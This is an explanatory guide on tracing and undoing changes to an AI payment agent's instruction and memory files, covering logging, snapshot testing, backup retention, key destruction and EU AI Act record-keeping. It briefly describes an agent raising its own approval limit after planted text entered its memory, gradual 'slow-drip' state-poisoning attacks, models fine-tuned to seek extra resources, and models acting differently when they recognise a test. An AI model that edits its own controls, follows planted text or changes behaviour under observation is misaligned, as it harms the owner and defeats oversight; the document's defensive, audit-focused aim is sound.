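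If users turn off automatic model switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. For an unattended agent, a pause may be safer than a change of model, but the work stops until someone notices.

Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up model switching themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists what they can record. Each reply includes the name of the model that produced it, and a field called `usage.iterations` lists the attempts. When a model declines a request and another takes over, the reply also contains a `fallback` marker. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send later requests in that conversation straight to the replacement model, and those replies have no marker because no model declined the requests. A harness that logged only the markers could record one switched reply when there were dozens, so it should log the model name every time.

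### Settings, tools and passing text

Behaviour can also change when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes the company had made around the model:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through before answering, from high to medium.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. On every later turn, the software discarded all but the most recent block of the model's reasoning, so the agent seemed forgetful and repeated itself.
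- On 16 April, it added an instruction to write less. Together with other changes to the system prompt, this reduced the quality of the code.

Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims. Session logs like these can show a change in behaviour without identifying its cause.

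A log of complete requests could have narrowed down the cause. Claude Code sent the effort level to the API as a setting, and the bug put an instruction in each request to keep only the latest reasoning. A proxy that saved only the conversation's text would have recorded neither.

Requests also contain descriptions of the tools the agent may use. Suppose the firm that supplies Marta's payment tool changes the description from "prepares a payment for approval" to "makes a payment". The agent might then use the tool differently even though `AGENTS.md` is unchanged. A proxy would capture the new wording, but if the firm changed only the code on its own server, Marta would have to rely on the firm's records. As evidence that the deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao and colleagues require the records of each run to identify the model, the matching version of the tool descriptions, and the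 version of each control, such as an approval step.

Some text affects the agent's behaviour without being saved to a state file. Marta might write in the chat that the oak can go through today, and the agent might act on that without saving it to memory. Only a record of the conversation would contain her message. The agent might also read payment terms on a supplier's website. The harness or proxy needs to save the text the agent received, not just the web address, because the supplier can change the page before anyone investigates.

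### Variation between runs

The £800 payment may also have happened by chance. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same files and the same request can lead to different actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of OpenAI models in which the same version's answers to repeated questions differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

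A single repeat is therefore weak evidence of whether a service has changed. In a small manual trial described in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change to the provider's infrastructure, but random variation could have produced the same result. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, does not guarantee that the same version of the model stays in service.

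### Small edits with large effects

Chance also complicates the opposite case, in which a file has changed and Marta wants to know whether the change matters. As with the extra zero in the approval limit, the length of the edit is little help. The first edit below removes four bytes and reverses a rule, while the second replaces a whole sentence with another that has the same meaning:

```
- Do not pay a new supplier without asking Marta.
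+ Do pay a new supplier without asking Marta.

- Marta must approve any payment over £500.
+ If a payment comes to more than £500, get Marta's approval first.
```

Even a careful reader can misjudge an edit, because a model may respond to wording in ways a person would not expect. The two-sentence instruction that Anthropic added on 16 April asked for at most 25 words between tool calls. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. It later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop. Marta could use the same method on a snapshot with several changed lines, restoring one old line at a time to find which changes affect the agent.

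### Running the old and new state side by side

To measure the effect of an edit, Marta can restore the old and new snapshots to separate virtual machines, each with a simulated mailbox and bank. She gives both agents the same invoices and counts the payments each makes that it should have referred to her. Both agents must use the same model, settings and tools, and automatic model switching should be off. *AI Assurance* (2026) treats a simultaneous change of model and prompt as the riskiest kind of update and recommends isolating one of them first. If Marta's provider has also replaced the model, she would ideally test both snapshots with both models, but the provider may have retired the old one. She can also alternate between the snapshots so that an unannounced change to the service partway through affects both about equally.

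Suppose the true rate of unwanted payments is 5% with the old files and 15% with the new ones. The standard error measures how much the observed difference typically varies by chance. For 100 runs on each side, it is:

```
sqrt( 0.05 x 0.95 / 100  +  0.15 x 0.85 / 100 )  =  0.042
```

The expected difference of 0.10 is about 2.4 standard errors. A common rule is to treat a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors as evidence of a real change, because chance alone would produce one that large only about 5% of the time.

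| Runs on each side | Expected unwanted payments, old and new | Expected difference in standard errors | Chance of passing 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 and 3 | 1.1 | About 19% |
| 100 | 5 and 15 | 2.4 | About 67% |
| 140 | 7 and 21 | 2.8 | About 80% |

The percentages are approximate, especially for 20 runs. With 20 runs, there is about a one in five chance that the new files produce no more unwanted payments than the old ones, even though the new files' true rate is three times as high. A test of 100 runs would still miss the change about a third of the time.

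Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Raising the limit from £500 to £5000 should be obvious after a few runs, provided the test includes invoices between those amounts. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, Kaplan's example, would require about 4,000 runs on each side.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Ten invoices tested ten times each provide less evidence than a hundred different invoices, because the agent may handle one of the ten badly every time. Kaplan accounts for a similar dependence between reworded versions of the same question by treating each group of six as one unit.

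Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two sets of runs from the same unchanged model. Marta could run the old snapshot against itself to see how much the results differ without any change. This is especially useful with the measure in *RADE* (2026), the share of requests for which two versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as acting or asking for approval. If an unchanged agent makes an unwanted payment on a random 5% of runs, two sets of runs will disagree on 9.5% of requests, so a disagreement rate of 9.5% could mean that nothing has changed. If the rate of unwanted payments then rises to 15%, the old and new versions will disagree on 18.5% of requests. As *RADE* points out, the measure also misses changes within one kind of outcome. It would not detect an agent that still paid but sent the wrong amount.

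An edit may be harmful even if testing finds no difference. If the agent makes 5 unwanted payments in 100 runs both with and without the edit, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±6 percentage points, so the true rate could still have doubled.

### What a comparison can miss

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more likely to seek extra resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests. A single score averaged over all the questions would have hidden this, because only some kinds of behaviour had changed. Marta should therefore count each kind of unwanted action separately. If she counts twenty kinds, she should expect about one to pass the 1.96 threshold by chance. She could repeat any surprising result with new invoices, as Kaplan did by writing new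 questions for two behaviours that had shifted in a preliminary run.

The amount of reasoning also mattered for the one model of the two that can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers did not reveal the harmful training even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. If this also holds for edits to instruction files, which Kaplan did not test, two snapshots could behave alike at high reasoning effort but differently after a change like the one Anthropic made on 4 March. Testing at both settings would cover this but would require twice as many runs.

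A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and a pretend bank may be easy to recognise. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected the results but could not rule it out.

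## How far back must the copies go, and which one can be trusted?

Marta could undo the edit to `AGENTS.md` easily because she noticed it within a day. Suppose her backup ran every hour and she noticed the £2,300 payment only on 25 March, when she read her bank statement. By then the backup would hold 720 copies from the past 30 days. She would have to work out when the approval limit changed and which copy to restore, and the copies might not go back far enough.

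### Finding the first altered copy

Marta can use a binary search to avoid reading all 720 copies. She opens the middle one first. If it has the £5000 limit, the first altered copy is that one or an earlier one, so she can ignore everything after it. If it has the £500 limit, she can ignore that copy and everything before it. She then opens the middle copy of those that remain.

If the copies run from midnight on 23 February to 23:00 on 24 March, the search goes like this:

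```
copy   time             limit    first altered copy is among
360     9 March 23:00   £5000      1 to 360
180     2 March 11:00   £500     181 to 360
270     6 March 05:00   £5000    181 to 270
225     4 March 08:00   £5000    181 to 225
203     3 March 10:00   £500     204 to 225
214     3 March 21:00   £5000    204 to 214
209     3 March 16:00   £5000    204 to 209
206     3 March 13:00   £500     207 to 209
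208     3 March 15:00   £500     209
```

After nine comparisons, Marta knows that the limit changed between 15:00 and 16:00 on 3 March, so she can start by checking the emails the agent read shortly before then. Searching 720 copies takes at most ten comparisons, because ten halvings are enough for up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) copies. Searching a year's 8,760 hourly copies would take at most 14.

Marta should search each copy for the £5000 line rather than compare its hash with the current file's. If the agent added a harmless rule on 10 March, every copy made before then would have a different hash from the current file, even those that already had the £5000 limit.

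### When the change did not stay in place

The halving search is reliable only if the limit, once raised, stayed up in every later copy. Suppose something had also raised it on the evening of 26 February and lowered it the next morning. The search above opens no copy from that night, so it would still lead to 3 March and miss the earlier change. If the limit had returned to £500 before 24 March, the latest copy would look normal and Marta might not search at all.

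The remedy is to check every copy. A program can do this quickly from the log, which already contains the hash of each file in each copy. It only has to list the times when the hash of `AGENTS.md` changed:

```
23 February 00:00   41d8
26 February 18:00   7c1e
27 February 07:00   41d8
 3 March    16:00   7c1e
```

Marta then has two versions to read instead of 720 copies, though the list still misses any change that was made and undone between two copies.

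Halving is more useful when each check takes a lot of work, for example when Marta has to start the agent from a copy and measure how it behaves. At 100 runs per copy, testing ten copies takes 1,000 runs and testing all 720 takes 72,000. But a test of that size detects a rise in unwanted payments from 5% to 15% only about 67% of the time. The search above opened five altered copies, and missing the change in any of them would send the search in the wrong direction. If the tests were independent, the chance of detecting the change in all five would be 0.67⁵, or about 13%. It is safer to list the distinct versions of the files and test each one more thoroughly.

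Some changes have no clear starting point. Chen and colleagues include "slow-drip" attacks in their classification, which spread a change over many small writes, although their experiments covered only single-step attacks. If the limit had risen from £500 to £600, then £800 and so on, which copy Marta treated as the first altered one would depend on which amount she considered wrong. She would have to read every change since the last version she was sure of.

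### Choosing the copy to restore

A recent copy may already contain the corruption, but restoring an older one discards legitimate work. Backup software cannot choose the right copy alone. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, an operator, a detector or another protected component has to identify the copy to restore.

A copy can pass every integrity check and still contain a harmful change. All the copies made since 16:00 on 3 March match their hashes in the log, but they all contain the £5000 limit. To trust a copy's contents, Marta also needs to know that it predates the first harmful change or that she approved that version of the file.

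The first harmful change may be in a different file. Planted text could have entered `MEMORY.md` on 27 February and led the agent to edit `AGENTS.md` four days later. Restoring everything from 15:00 on 3 March would then bring back the £500 limit together with the text that caused the agent to change it. Marta should therefore look for unexplained changes in every state file, including those made before the date her search found.

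Even from the best copy, a full restore discards every legitimate change made since the corruption began. Chen and colleagues estimated this loss for single sessions by counting how many different items of state the agent changed in each of their 236 ordinary sessions. An operator who went back to the start of a session would lose those changes.

| Kind of work | Sessions | Average items changed | Median | Most in one session |
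|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | 60 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Computer operations | 66 | 2.09 | 2 | 3 |
| General assistance | 50 | 0.74 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 236 | 0.99 | 1 | 3 |

The median session changed one item, but the amount lost by undoing a session depends heavily on the agent's job. Undoing a typical coding session would lose no state, while undoing a typical operations session would lose changes to two items. The count does not measure how much work went into each item, so a corrected phone number and a rewritten set of rules both count as one.

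Chen and colleagues warn against multiplying these figures to cover a longer period. The list of state for their test agent has only ten entries, so thirty sessions at 0.99 items each cannot add up to a loss of about 30 different items. An agent that updates `MEMORY.md` in all thirty sessions has changed one item thirty times. The number of affected items therefore levels off, although the amount of lost work can keep growing. Marta can measure her own loss directly by comparing the copy from 3 March with the current files.

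She has several options:

| What Marta restores | What she loses | What harm may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Every file from the latest copy | At most an hour of changes | The £5000 limit |
| Every file from 15:00 on 3 March | Three weeks of legitimate changes | Planted text that arrived before then |
| Only `AGENTS.md` from 15:00 on 3 March | Later legitimate changes to that file | Planted text in `MEMORY.md` or elsewhere |
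| Every file from 15:00 on 3 March, plus later changes that she has read and accepted | Changes she rejects or overlooks | Earlier planted text, or a harmful change she accepts by mistake |

The last option takes the most reading but is realistic for a small workshop, where three weeks of notes may fill a few pages. It has less experimental support than a full restore, because Chen and colleagues did not test selective repairs or ways to keep several restored files consistent with each other. They also did not test methods for estimating when corruption began.

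### Saving the altered state first

Marta should save the agent's current state before she restores anything, because a restore overwrites evidence. The latest hourly copy is not a full substitute because it could be almost an hour old and contains only the files on the backup program's list. A script the agent wrote, an invoice it downloaded or the harness's own transcripts might exist only on the agent's machine.

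If the agent runs in a virtual machine, Marta could proceed as follows:

1. Pause the machine from the host. Shutting it down would lose whatever exists only in its working memory.
2. Copy the disk and the working memory from the host.
3. Add the hash of this copy to the log and send the accountant a new checkpoint.
4. Lock the copy and suspend the clean-up job that deletes old snapshots.
5. Restore the chosen files on a different machine.

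The fourth step matters because the clean copies can expire during an investigation. If the workshop keeps copies for 30 days, the one from 15:00 on 3 March expires on 2 April, eight days after Marta noticed the problem.

The saved state is also useful after the restore. It contains the agent's notes of payments made since 3 March, which the restored agent will need. She can also use it to compare how the agent behaves with the old and new files. If she finds an email in which she did ask for a £5,000 limit, she can reverse the restore.

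### Keeping copies longer than it takes to notice

In this example, Marta noticed the edit after 22 days. If the workshop had kept copies for only 14 days, the oldest would date from 11 March and would already have the £5000 limit. A halving search would end at that copy and show only that the change happened earlier. No copy with the old limit would be left to restore.

The retention period therefore has to satisfy this condition:

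```
retention period  >  time until someone notices
                     + time to find and lock a clean copy
                     + one backup interval
```

The backup interval is there because the last clean copy may date from almost a full interval before the change.

How long a change goes unnoticed depends on which checks the operator relies on. If Marta relies on a monthly bank statement, a payment made just after one statement will not appear until the next, about a month later. The agent may also follow the altered rule for some time before a large invoice arrives. Keeping copies for 30 days is therefore too short, and 90 days would leave a reasonable margin. If an annual audit is the only check, the operator needs to keep copies for more than a year.

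To cover a year, Marta could keep every hourly copy from the last 30 days and one a day for the other 335 days, which comes to 1,055 copies instead of 8,760. She could then date an older change only to within a day, and a change that lasted a single afternoon could be lost when its hourly copies expired. To avoid this, the clean-up job could also keep every copy in which the hash of an instruction or settings file differs from its hash in the previous copy.

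### How much space the copies need

Suppose the agent's state takes up 20 MB and 1% of it, or 0.2 MB, changes every hour. Over 30 days the two ways of storing it compare as follows:

```
a full copy every hour:       720 x 20 MB            =  14.4 GB
one full copy, then changes:  20 MB + 719 x 0.2 MB   =  about 0.16 GB
```

Over a year the totals would be about 175 GB and 1.8 GB, excluding the backup program's own data, which is usually small by comparison. An agent that keeps a large database could need much more, but for text files the price of storage is rarely a good reason to delete copies after two weeks.

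When backups store only the changes, damage to the piece of data that contains a rule also damages every copy that uses that piece. Making a separate full copy each day limits the harm. It brings the 30-day total to about 0.74 GB, still a twentieth of the space that hourly full copies would take.

### Erasing what a locked copy contains

Long retention is harder to reconcile with a duty to delete. Suppose the agent writes in `MEMORY.md` that a delivery driver is off work with a named illness, and the driver asks Marta to delete the note. EU data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Marta can remove the line from the live file, but if it has been there for three weeks, it is also in about 500 hourly copies. Under the strictest kind of retention lock, she cannot delete any of those copies until the retention period ends.

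Leaked secrets cause a similar problem, but it is easier to solve because secrets can be replaced, unlike the driver's medical history. If the agent saves a password in its notes, Marta can change it, and the old password in the copies becomes useless.

The simplest precaution is to keep such data out of the copies, for example by telling the agent not to record health details, which helps but is unreliable. A shorter lock limits how long the data stays, but it also gives Marta less time to recover from an unnoticed edit. She also needs a list of completed erasures, stored separately from the snapshots, because restoring an old copy would bring the driver's note back.

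### Destroying the key instead of the data

Encryption lets the operator make data unreadable without deleting the locked file. The backup program creates a random key, encrypts the data with it and sends only the encrypted version to locked storage. It keeps the key in a separate store that permits deletion. To erase the data, the operator destroys every copy of the key. Nobody can then read the encrypted file, but it remains in place and still matches its hash in the log.

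The aiAuthZ gateway has a feature that Kodathala calls "crypto-erasure". It clears the encrypted contents of old log rows and keeps their hashes, but it does not destroy any key. The gateway encrypts all its sensitive data under a single master key, so destroying that key would make every user's records unreadable. Clearing the contents requires storage that allows changes, so it would not work on a locked copy. An older backup of the gateway's database would still contain the cleared messages, and anyone with the master key could read them.

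Destroying a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. A separate key for each day would not solve the driver's problem, because his note is in every day's copy of `MEMORY.md`, and destroying all those keys would also erase everything else the agent remembered. A key for each person would be better, but agents often write notes about several people in one file. Marta would have to make the agent keep a separate file for each person, which the backup program could then encrypt with that person's key.

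Separate keys can also increase storage. The same text encrypted under two unrelated keys gives different results, so the backup program cannot detect that it is unchanged. If each hourly copy had its own key, the 30-day total would return to 14.4 GB. Using the same key for every copy of one person's file avoids most of this increase.

Anyone who can destroy the keys can make all 720 locked copies useless without deleting any of them, so the agent's machine must not have that permission. The key store needs its own backups in case of a disk failure, but when someone requests erasure, every backup of the relevant key must be found and destroyed too, because any that remains could still decrypt the data.

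Destroying a key also does not affect text that someone has already decrypted and saved. Someone could also guess the text of a short note and check each guess against a hash of the unencrypted text. Adding a long random value to the note before hashing it, and destroying that value along with the key, prevents this. The encrypted data still exists too, and could become readable if someone later breaks the encryption. Kodathala presents crypto-erasure as a way to erase personal data while keeping the log unbroken, but does not analyse whether the remaining hashes would satisfy data-protection law. The same legal question arises when an operator destroys a key and keeps the encrypted file.

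### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The law also sets a minimum retention period for some systems. The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second covers AI in products that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that pays a workshop's invoices matches none of these examples, but one that screens job applicants might well count as high-risk.

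*Article 12*, the EU AI Act's record-keeping rule as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

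According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers, the firms that supply such systems, must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets a similar six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026. The current dates are:

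| System | When the logging and retention duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in most Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Not directly; the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use before these dates | Only after a significant change to their design |
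| Such existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The duties may be narrower for some products. Under the amendment, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit certain requirements, possibly including those on logging, because other product laws already give equivalent protection.

Article 12 covers events and does not mention hash chains, snapshots of an agent's instructions, or storage that the agent cannot alter. Zhao and colleagues point out that it also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. An operator could therefore keep the required logs for six months and still be unable to show what `AGENTS.md` contained on a given day. Hourly copies of the 20 MB of state over the same six months would take about 0.9 GB if the program stored only the changes.

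The six-month minimum does not override privacy law. Article 19 lets other laws, particularly those on personal data, make exceptions, and the amended Act confirms that EU data-protection law still applies. A firm that uses an AI agent for hiring should avoid locking applicants' messages and the log's hashes together for the same fixed period. It could lock the hashes and timestamps, and encrypt each applicant's messages under a separate key.

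An authority may also require a firm to keep more than its normal policy does. The European Union's AI Office can order operators of the systems it supervises directly to retain any data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. The operator must then be able to stop the clean-up job and the scheduled destruction of keys before the next run.
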